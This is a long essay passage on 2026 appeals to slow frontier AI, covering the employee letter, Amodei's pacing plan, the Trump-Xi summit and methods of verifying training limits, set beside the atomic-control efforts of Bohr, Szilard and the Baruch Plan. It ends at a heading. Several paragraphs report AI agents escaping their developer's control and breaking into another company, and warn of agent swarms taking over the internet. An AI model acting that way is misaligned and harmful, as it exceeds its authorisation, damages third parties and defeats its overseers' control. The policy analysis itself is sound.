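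In March 2026 an unusual mix of organisations endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. They include the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as well as the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. The religious endorsers are associations such as the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum rather than individual churches. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America both endorsed it, as did PauseAI, a member of Guerreschi's coalition. The declaration repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence and also demands off switches for powerful systems and legal liability for the companies, among other things. A teachers' union can raise the subject with members of Congress who would ignore a computer scientist. However, teachers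 and actors also have jobs to protect from AI, so their endorsement doesn't show that superintelligence is their main worry.

On 28 July, 1,171 employees of AI companies published the next appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked for the ability to slow development and did not call for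 a pause.

The signatories also disagreed about what should come next. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

OpenAI helped to shape the wording of the employees' letter, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so this was not a revolt against their bosses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had already discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*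 quotes OpenAI's view that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which left the company free to continue for now. The Indian Express noted that the letter came days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026), who had previously seen a slowdown as a future need, called for companies to start slowing the improvement of their models. He gave two reasons. Since the summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

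Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuous access like that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. Later, the US and China might agree on a "speed limit" for recursive self-improvement.

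Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of research on today's models could greatly reduce the danger. Pacing, as he uses the term, would let companies keep training new models but require them to take enough time to make the models safe and let outsiders confirm it.

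Altman appealed more directly to the two presidents, telling Fortune on 11 September that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they reached an agreement on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders went further than either executive, and his appeal is the closest of these to what Guerreschi wants. After Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all backed a slower pace, Sanders wrote that people racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, not just ease off the accelerator. He wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *Hit brakes, ban superintelligence*.

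Conservative writers, including one in the Washington Examiner, made their own appeals to Trump, and campaigners could also cite polls to him. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, 64% of American adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was shown to be safe, or that nobody should ever build it. Few people would object to safety in a survey, though, and the institute had an interest in the result.

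### The replies from Washington and Beijing

Both governments answered on 14 September, ten days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would get in the way of sound global governance. Forlini (2026) reports both replies in the Fortune article *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*.

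Trump also phoned Jensen Huang while Huang was speaking on stage. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress". The call suggests that Huang could exchange views with the president directly, without an open letter.

In their replies, Trump rejected outside controls in general, whereas Guo objected to how Americans described the danger and said he wanted global governance to succeed. Paul Triolo, a technology specialist at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue" on the safety of frontier models. But Triolo thought any agreement was a long way off, because the two countries had not even settled which models governments should test and how.

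### Why the appeal looked like an American plan to stay ahead

Chinese commentators had good reasons to be suspicious. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article in favour of a slowdown, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and the Chinese share at about 15%. Freezing capacity at today's levels would preserve this five-to-one American advantage. A freeze would also interrupt China's progress in model quality, where the country has been catching up much faster.

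Amodei also wrote as the head of a leading American company, and asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China, stop smugglers and prevent Chinese companies from distilling American models without permission. He wanted the democracies to hold a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A Chinese reader could easily conclude that he wanted to slow both countries down and then keep China behind. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, which described his proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong told Forlini that the essay was self-serving and had come just as the American lead was shrinking.

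Americans also raised doubts about Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that companies racing for customers and investors would produce bad results, but he did not think the industry should police itself. Amodei's plan partly meets this objection because it asks governments to make outside evaluators compulsory, but it leaves much of the design to companies that would benefit if the rules kept smaller competitors out.

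Amodei responds to the charge of protecting an American lead by arguing that the lead would give the US room to slow down. Suppose the Americans are seven months ahead and drop to half speed while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month on them every month and catches up after fourteen months. In that time the Americans have made seven months' worth of progress, so they have delayed their work by seven months. If they had slowed down more, China would have caught up sooner and the delay would still have been seven months. A country that slows down alone can therefore delay its work by no more than its original lead before it falls behind.

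Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. That is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for, so he needs a longer lead, an agreement with China or both. This comparison assumes that China's speed doesn't depend on America's, but Chinese companies that learn from American models would probably slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly.

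Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want the United States to have a longer lead, which would give it more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. They are more doubtful than Amodei about pacing, because they aren't sure its benefits would outweigh its downsides. They would prepare now, but would push companies to move resources from the riskiest work into safety or wider use of existing models only if the automation of AI research reached a dangerous level.

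The weak point in Amodei's answer is its timing. He thinks a dangerous swarm could appear within a year, but he expects a wider lead to give the two countries more room to negotiate over three to five years. His first two steps would delay the most dangerous systems for a while by slowing American companies, which are ahead. After that he would need China to agree, and his essay gives it little reason to do so apart from the shared danger. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article by Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026), starts from the premise that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get limits that bind both countries. Under their plan, Washington could trade away the pressure on China, whereas Amodei wants to keep the chip controls while the two governments cooperate.

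Either approach would have to account for how China could retaliate. Kyle Chan of Brookings told NDTV that Washington has to be careful because Beijing can restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones, and because American data centres contain many Chinese components.

### Why some people think racing is safer

Trump's view that the winner of the AI race wins everything can support a serious safety argument. If advanced AI gives its owner a decisive military or economic advantage, the danger depends partly on who gets it first. An American slowdown that China didn't match could let the Chinese Communist Party set the rules for everyone. It could also make the strongest models more widely available, since Chinese companies often release theirs for anyone to download.

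People who hold this view also think that AI will be the best defence against AI. A company with a strong model can find and repair weaknesses in software before an attacker with a weaker model discovers them. Amodei accepts much of this. In his writing about Anthropic, he has long argued that a careful company at the front of the field can get its competitors to copy its safety practices, although he admits that its presence there also speeds up AI development. Slowing down would also harm people by delaying cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later.

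Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) attacks the evidence for a slowdown. It points out that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of fake news and spam, and that the model turned out to be harmless. The article also warns that large companies can afford new rules more easily than small ones, and that an international agreement might let foreign governments influence what Americans may say. It supports demanding safer systems but opposes letting governments decide how fast people may work.

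In July 2026, OpenAI, one of the leading developers, failed to control its own agents, and they broke into another company. The case for slowing down no longer depended on guesses about what a model might do, as the failed warning about GPT-2 had. The incident also weakens the argument for racing, which works only if the leading developers can control their models and prevent other people from stealing them. A country gains little by being first to build a system it can't control.

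People who favor racing have a stronger argument about cheating. If the United States kept to an agreed limit and China secretly ignored it, Americans could end up worse off than with no agreement, and Chinese officials have the same worry about the United States. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether each country could find out what the other was doing.

### How the two countries could check a slowdown

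The Korea Times article proposes slowing AI down first and using the time to build ways of detecting secret projects. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for building the tools first. That order is easier to defend to a suspicious government because nobody would have to trust a rival without checks, but it would take longer. Amodei thinks a complete worldwide pause is unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

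Inspectors would have something physical to look for, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Training runs are harder to detect from abroad than nuclear tests, which send shock waves across borders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed recent study, identifies six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI, through security features built into chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and people such as whistleblowers. It also warns that nobody has yet built or seriously tested many of the devices.

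**Counting chips** is a natural place to start because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. Governments could keep a register of serial numbers, and inspectors could check a random sample at data centres. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, a sample of about 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But sampling can't detect chips that were never registered. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, and China also makes its own. Inspectors would therefore need access to factories as well as data centres. Each government could use the register to estimate how much computing power the other has, but not to learn how the other uses it.

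**Power use** is the least intrusive thing to monitor, because satellites can photograph cooling equipment and electrical substations, and infrared images show where a building gives off heat. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, needs about 1.4 kilowatts once the server and cooling are included, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A site that size is hard to hide, although a government could put it next to an aluminium smelter or run it on its own generators.

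Smaller projects are much harder to detect. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s working for 100 days can perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ calculations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-4 in 2023. They would need only about 14 megawatts, no more than an ordinary data centre. A developer could also split a larger run among several such sites, though training would be slower. Satellite images of a busy data centre do not show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

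**Inspecting data centres** can help with that last question. In conventional training, chips must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that serve customers can work in small groups. Inspectors could check the cabling and require slow connections between groups, which would make a large training run impractical. They would also need cameras, seals or surprise visits, because the operator might rewire the building after they left. Newer training methods make this harder, because a model spends much of its training producing answers and learning from the ones that score well, and producing answers looks much like serving customers. Inspections would also be far more intrusive than satellites. Companies would worry about trade secrets, and neither army would want foreigners in a building where it runs its own systems.

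**Records made by the chips** could show what the chips had been doing. Yonadav Shavit set out the basic method in 2023. At random moments, a chip would save a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would later give inspectors its training code, data and saved copies of the model from different stages. The inspectors would rerun a short, randomly chosen stretch of training. If the result matched the next saved copy and the fingerprints, the developer's account would be credible. A fingerprint that matched nothing in that account would point to a secret training run.

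Doing this requires access to a company's most valuable secrets. A partial solution is to repeat the calculation on a guarded computer inside the company's building that reports only whether the result matched. Both governments would have to trust that computer and the chips' records. A developer could try to alter the chip's software or use older chips that keep no records. China fears tampering, so it might find separate devices attached to the network cables easier to accept than recorders inside American chips, because engineers from both countries could build and examine the devices together.

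People inside the companies can notice things that no machine records. A whistleblower might report a secret project even if it used little electricity. Amodei would give embedded evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops to check whether employees follow the rules they claim to follow. This is a strong check within one country, but Beijing is very unlikely to give American evaluators the same access to a Chinese laboratory, and the Pentagon is very unlikely to accept Chinese ones. Each country could use its own evaluators, but the other would then have to decide whether to believe them.

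With enough work, these methods might support a limit on the largest training runs. The employees who signed the July letter were worried about the automation of AI research, and a limit on that would be harder to verify. Agents can do research by running many experiments that are each too small to attract attention, and from outside the building their work may look like ordinary software development. Inspectors would have to know what the agents were working on, which would be much more intrusive than counting chips.

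Limiting the speed of AI development also requires a way to measure it. The Korea Times reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but that they use no common measure. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a description of what to do. Bessent expects the two governments to compare testing methods. They could begin by testing the same model separately and exchanging the results, without revealing anything about their own secret projects.

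### Agenda and outcome

On the day the two governments replied, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the summit's agenda. The appeals probably helped, although the May agreement to hold official talks came before them. AI safety had become popular well outside the industry. Joe Rogan and Tucker Carlson, two of the broadcasters on Guerreschi's list, had both interviewed people who warn of extinction, though there is no public sign that his coalition arranged either interview.

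The appeals had much less visible effect on the outcome. The presidents agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but not on a slower pace, a ban on superintelligence or even Amodei's narrow first steps on biological weapons and testing. The channel resembles what some campaigners wanted, and American officials proposed an alert system only eight days after Amodei's essay, but the Hugging Face attack two months earlier had already given officials a good reason to want one. The same incidents alarmed both groups, so the timing doesn't show that one persuaded the other.

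The publicity may also have made a larger agreement harder to reach. A president can ignore a private proposal or return to it later, but in September both governments had to respond in public, and Trump's reply committed him to a position he would find embarrassing to abandon.

The appeals had a clearer effect on the American companies. OpenAI too promised to accept embedded evaluators. On 29 September, about two weeks after dismissing Amodei's essay, Trump joined the heads of six technology companies in signing a voluntary accord that recommended similar steps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) welcomed the accord and the incident channel and said that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He still opposed a pause and wanted to keep the chip controls. He now also called for legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and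 speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Such a law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but it would give American inspectors practice at work that nobody has yet done on a large scale.

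## Atomic scientists and heads of state, from Bohr to the Baruch Plan

The first scientists who asked leaders to restrain the atomic bomb were helping to build it in the Manhattan Project, the secret American wartime programme, just as Amodei and Altman are helping to build AI. Niels Bohr took his case to Roosevelt and Churchill in person in 1944, and Leo Szilard tried to get a memorandum and then a petition to Truman in 1945. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, helped to draft a plan for international control at the State Department's request. An altered version became American policy as the Baruch Plan, from which Guerreschi's coalition takes its name.

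### What Bohr asked for

Bohr, who founded the quantum theory of the atom, fled occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and joined the British scientists on the atomic bomb project. In London, he learned how far the work had got and began to worry about what would happen after the war. He set out his argument in a memorandum for Roosevelt dated 3 July 1944, and later published much of it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950).

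He began from the fact that the American and British lead was temporary. The project was immense, but it had taken less effort than anyone expected, and its scientists kept finding easier ways to make the explosive material. Other industrial countries would therefore catch up, working in secret. Ordinary checks could not prevent a secret race. Governments would have to open their factories and military preparations to one another, and none would do that unless all the others did the same and everyone became safer as a result.

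Bohr thought timing would decide whether Moscow listened. Raising the subject would look like a friendly offer if the Western allies did it while the Soviet Union was still fighting beside them and the bomb was unfinished, but like coercion if they waited until they had bombs. He also saw the offer as a test, because the allies could judge each other's sincerity only by asking what each was ready to concede.

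In a second memorandum, in March 1945, Bohr suggested that governments begin by asking one another what they would do if the physics, which everyone already knew in outline, led to an atomic weapon. He did not propose giving Stalin the design. Oppenheimer wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr wanted Roosevelt, or somebody with his authority, to talk privately to Stalin before any public explanation.

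The weak point of Bohr's proposal was that it depended on Stalin. Bohr had friends among Soviet physicists and knew that openness would be out of character for their government. He hoped that a generous offer might change that, but this was a lot to expect from one conversation. Still, telling Stalin about the project would have revealed less than opponents feared, because Soviet spies had already reported it to Moscow.

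### Two meetings and the Hyde Park note

Bohr gained access to leaders through people who trusted him personally. Sir John Anderson, the British minister in charge of the atomic work, liked Bohr's ideas but would not back him officially (Aaserud, 2006, *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*). In Washington, Bohr talked to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of Roosevelt's. Frankfurter spoke to the president early in 1944, then told Bohr that Roosevelt was interested and wanted to discuss the matter with Churchill. Bohr took this message to London, though he had only Frankfurter's word for it.

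Bohr needed several more allies, including Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, to get a meeting with the prime minister. One of them, Sir Henry Dale of the Royal Society, feared that Bohr would fail because of his "mild, philosophical vagueness" and "inarticulate whisper". The meeting took place on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings. Churchill and Cherwell argued with each other, and Bohr had little chance to speak.

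Bohr tried to repair the damage in a letter six days later, but it was hardly clearer. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) compared the physicists with alchemists and their reactions with the interior of stars. He mentioned a possible "competition" and the problem of control, and passed on Roosevelt's interest, but did not mention the Soviet Union. Churchill could have read the whole letter without learning what Bohr wanted him to do.

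Roosevelt was much friendlier when he received Bohr on 26 August. Frankfurter had given him the July memorandum, and he promised to raise the matter with Churchill at their next meeting. Bohr left greatly encouraged. On 7 September he sent another letter urging an agreement on international control, according to the Russian journal that later published it as *The letter of Niels Bohr to President Roosevelt of the USA* (1944). Oppenheimer thought a supplementary note, probably this one, might have done harm because Bohr suggested in it that friendships between scientists of different countries could help prepare for an agreement.

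Less than two weeks later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill initialled a short note on "tube alloys", the British code name for the project (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*). They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to reach an agreement on its control. They said they might use it against Japan "after mature consideration" and would keep working together after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr should be locked up, or at least made to see that he was close to "mortal crimes".

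Much of the suspicion came from the way Bohr had made his approach. Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist and old friend, had written to invite him to Moscow. Bohr had drafted his refusal with the British secret service, but the contact still looked bad. Frankfurter had no clearance to know about the bomb, and *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records Roosevelt asking on 22 September how he had found out. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, guessed that a disgruntled physicist had told Frankfurter, and Roosevelt remembered that the same man had been to see Eleanor Roosevelt.

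Bush's memo also shows how distorted Bohr's proposal had become. Bush thought Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace that Britain and America would keep by controlling the bomb themselves. Bohr had proposed nearly the opposite of this last point.

Bush and Cherwell both defended Bohr to the president, and Bush's own view was close to Bohr's. Only days before, he and James Conant, his deputy on the project, had given the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, a paper on post-war control. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia. The day after speaking to the president, in *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), he complained that Roosevelt was settling post-war policy without his normal advisers. Bush seems not to have known about the Hyde Park note. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated copy of his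 agreement with Churchill, and Stimson had to ask the British for one.

Bohr had reached both leaders within four months, which few outsiders manage, but he came away under suspicion. He had gone around the officials most likely to support him, so when Churchill objected at Hyde Park, nobody was there to explain what Bohr meant. His ideas got further through officials, though more slowly. Bush passed the memoranda to Stimson in the spring of 1945, and Stimson set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb and its future control. But Bush and Conant had already been working on control, so it is hard to say how much influence Bohr had on the committee.

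### Szilard and Byrnes

Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory, had helped start the effort in 1939 by getting Albert Einstein to write to Roosevelt about uranium. By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and Szilard found no sign that any senior official was considering how the bomb would affect relations with Russia. He wrote a memorandum that warned of an arms race, suggested delaying the bomb's use and asked for international control. Einstein wrote another letter to introduce him, although secrecy prevented Szilard from telling Einstein what his concerns were.

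Eleanor Roosevelt gave Szilard an appointment for 8 May. He showed the memorandum to his director, Arthur Compton, expecting a scolding for going outside official channels, but Compton hoped the president would read it. Szilard recalled that less than five minutes after he returned to his office, Compton's assistant came in and told him the president had died.

Szilard knew many people who could have reached Roosevelt, but nobody who could reach Truman. He reasoned that the project was so large that it must employ somebody from Kansas City, where Truman had begun his political career. Three days later he had a White House appointment. Truman's appointments secretary, Matthew Connelly, read the memorandum, admitted that the Kansas City connection had made him suspicious, and sent Szilard to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Stanford University's chronology dates the visit to 25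 May.

Szilard could not understand why Truman wanted him to see Byrnes, a retired official. He did not know that Truman was about to make Byrnes secretary of state, or that Byrnes was already the president's personal representative on the Interim Committee. The meeting was a much better opportunity than Szilard realized, but it went badly.

Szilard argued that if the United States used the bomb on Japan, Russia might soon build its own. Byrnes replied that General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had told him Russia had no uranium. Szilard pointed out that the Russians could get rich ore from Czechoslovakia and almost certainly had poorer ore at home that was good enough for a bomb. He then suggested keeping the bomb secret, without even testing it, until the government had a policy. Byrnes asked how he would get Congress to pay for more atomic research after it had spent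 two billion dollars with nothing to show for it. Szilard later decided that Byrnes had been right to object, since the government would never have made a policy without public pressure.

Byrnes and Szilard disagreed about Russia. Byrnes thought that a show of American power would make the Russians "more manageable" in eastern Europe, and reminded Szilard that he came from Hungary and would not want the Red Army to stay there. Szilard, who feared an arms race that could destroy both countries, was "completely flabbergasted". Byrnes did not pass the memorandum to Truman, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The dialogue comes from recollections that Szilard recorded years later, but Byrnes confirmed in his memoirs that the meeting had gone badly, writing that Szilard's manner and his wish to take part in making policy had made a poor impression.

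### The Franck Report and the petition

Groves was furious that Szilard had handed a secret paper to Byrnes. To calm things down, Compton gave the Chicago scientists an official outlet, a committee under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), finished on 11 June, predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

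The Franck Report asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on an uninhabited island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. It warned that a surprise attack on a city would make it very hard to persuade other countries that the United States wanted to abolish such weapons. If officials thought agreement was impossible, it said, they should delay revealing the bomb and use the time to build a larger lead, because the arms race would begin as soon as anyone saw one explode. For international control, it suggested first rationing uranium ore, since every bomb needed it.

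The advice came too late to have much chance. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton took the Chicago paper to the committee's scientific advisers at Los Alamos on 14 June, according to Stanford University. The advisers, who included Oppenheimer, replied that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, but they recommended talking to the allies, including Russia, before using the bomb. At Potsdam in July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a powerful new weapon, and said nothing about controlling it.

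Szilard no longer expected to stop the bombing, but he wanted the scientists' moral objection on record. Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed the first version of his petition, dated 3 July, which asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. Seventy people signed a milder version on 17 July, which accepted that Truman might use the bomb if Japan refused detailed, published terms of surrender. A poll of 150 Chicago scientists suggests that opinion in the laboratory was milder than Szilard's. The most popular choice was holding a military demonstration in Japan and then giving Japan another chance to surrender.

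Franck and several others agreed to sign only if the petition went through official channels. Szilard feared that officials would delay it, and they did. Compton forwarded it to the army on 24 July, and Groves received it the next day and kept it until 1 August. It then went to Stimson's office while Truman was abroad. The Interim Committee's secretary wrote in a 1946 memorandum that the proper authorities had already settled the question, so sending the petition on would have been pointless. Szilard's editors cite this memorandum and conclude that Truman never saw the petition.

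It would probably have changed nothing if he had. Byrnes and the committee had given their advice in June, and Truman was hoping to end the war within weeks. Still, the scientists had gained more access through their unofficial approach than through the official one, which was simply filed. The unofficial approach got them a long conversation with Byrnes, who soon became secretary of state.

### A plan the government had asked for

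In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. In December Byrnes went to Moscow and proposed a United Nations commission on the subject. Two senators then asked what the promised "safeguards" would be. Byrnes had no answer, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. The committee appointed a panel of experts under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The panel included three industrial executives and Oppenheimer, who taught the others the physics and did much of the drafting.

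The panel finished the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946. It rejected both a simple promise to outlaw the bomb and a ban that relied on inspectors alone. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so an inspector at a nationally owned plant has to work out what the owner intends, while the owner has strong reasons to hide information.

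The panel proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run all dangerous operations, from uranium mines to the plants that made explosive material. Countries and companies would be free to do the rest, including most research. Any uranium separation plant that did not belong to the authority would be a violation, so inspectors would no longer need to establish what it was for. The authority would also do advanced research, which could attract scientists good enough to recognise a new route to a bomb.

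A government might still seize the authority's plants on its own soil. The panel therefore wanted to spread the plants around the world, so that the other powers would have some too and would get a warning long before the seized ones produced an arsenal. The plan did not include automatic punishment. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the United States would have to share its knowledge and eventually its installations, but argued that this would only speed up the loss of a monopoly that was ending anyway.

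Much of this plan resembles what Bohr had asked for, and Oppenheimer had listened to his ideas at Los Alamos. Bohr was disappointed, because he wanted complete openness at the centre of the plan. The larger difference was in how the ideas reached the government. This time, scientists wrote the answer to a question that senators had asked Byrnes and that he had been unable to answer.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

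Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom senators trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Baruch, 1946, *The Baruch Plan*). He kept the international authority but also proposed swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the agreement, which permanent members of the Security Council could not use their veto to escape.

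He also proposed that the authority first survey the world's uranium and take control of mines and plants, in stages that the treaty would fix. Once the controls and penalties were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining knowledge.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), which covered weapons based on atomic energy. The draft reversed the order of steps in the American plan, as the New Zealand press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* shows.

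| | American plan | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mines and plants | An international authority owns or manages them | Each country keeps its own |
| Violations | UN punishment without a veto | Each country punishes its own violators, under laws passed within six months |
| Existing American bombs | Given up after controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

In July, Gromyko defended leaving punishment to each nation as a matter of sovereignty. The Dutch delegate replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including the one on poisoning wells, according to *Soviet's Proposal*. By August, Gromyko was saying that nobody disputed the need for some kind of control, but he objected to being told to accept the American plan or have no convention at all, the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported.

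Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. The Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the draft report, according to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946). On 30 December the commission adopted it by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto, according to Kihss's *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). The vote was not binding, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Talks continued into 1948 without result.

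### Why it failed

Gromyko attacked the veto clause more than any other part of the plan, and Baruch could have dropped it without losing much. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight it, whatever the voting rules were. Acheson thought the threat of guaranteed punishment added nothing to the treaty and would almost certainly end any chance of Soviet agreement. But even without the clause, the plan would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet uranium mines, and nothing in the Soviet draft suggests that Moscow would have accepted that.

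The order of steps was a more serious obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, Stalin would have had to show foreigners where his uranium and factories were while the United States still had bombs and aircraft to drop them. If Washington then decided that the controls weren't good enough, it could keep its bombs and would have a better list of targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. The United States risked somewhat less, since its engineers could have rebuilt a few bombs sooner than anyone else could build a first one. Matching each Soviet disclosure with an American reduction might have narrowed the gap, but in six months neither government "budged an inch", in the words of the official history *The Manhattan Project*.

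Even a better sequence would probably have failed, because Stalin had already decided to get a bomb. He put Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov, his foreign minister, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. This is the strongest of the explanations, but it leaves some doubt, because a leader who fears a rival's weapon will try to build his own during negotiations whether or not he would accept a good offer.

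Washington never made an offer that would have settled the doubt. The American army was demobilising quickly, Soviet troops were in eastern Europe, and the bomb seemed the obvious counterweight to them. Truman told Baruch in July that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure nobody else could arm. That month, while the commission was meeting in New York, the navy exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Many officials also believed, as Groves did, that the Russians would need far longer than the Chicago scientists had estimated, so they saw no hurry to trade away the American lead.

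The records show that Roosevelt and Churchill misunderstood Bohr's proposal, but not that it would have worked. The argument for listening to Bohr is that he wanted to approach Stalin before there were any bombs to give up and before Beria's programme began. The Soviet project was still small in 1944, and a private question would have been an easy way to learn something about Stalin's intentions. But Stalin knew about the Manhattan Project from his spies and might have taken a vague offer of openness as a trick.

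Nobody outside government had put a proposal directly to Stalin either. Szilard wanted to write to him in 1947 but could not get the permission he thought the Logan Act required, so he published the letter in a magazine as *To Stalin*. He did not get a private conversation with a Soviet leader until 1960, when Nikita Khrushchev received him in New York.

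## Norman Cousins, Pugwash and the treaties of 1963 and 1972

Khrushchev met Szilard for two hours on 5 October 1960, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Over the next twelve years the American and Soviet governments set up a direct line between their leaders, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and limited their defences against missiles. Private citizens worked on all three agreements. The magazine editor Norman Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev when the test-ban talks stalled. Scientists at the Pugwash conferences debated missile defence for years before their governments negotiated about it.

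### Szilard and the hotline

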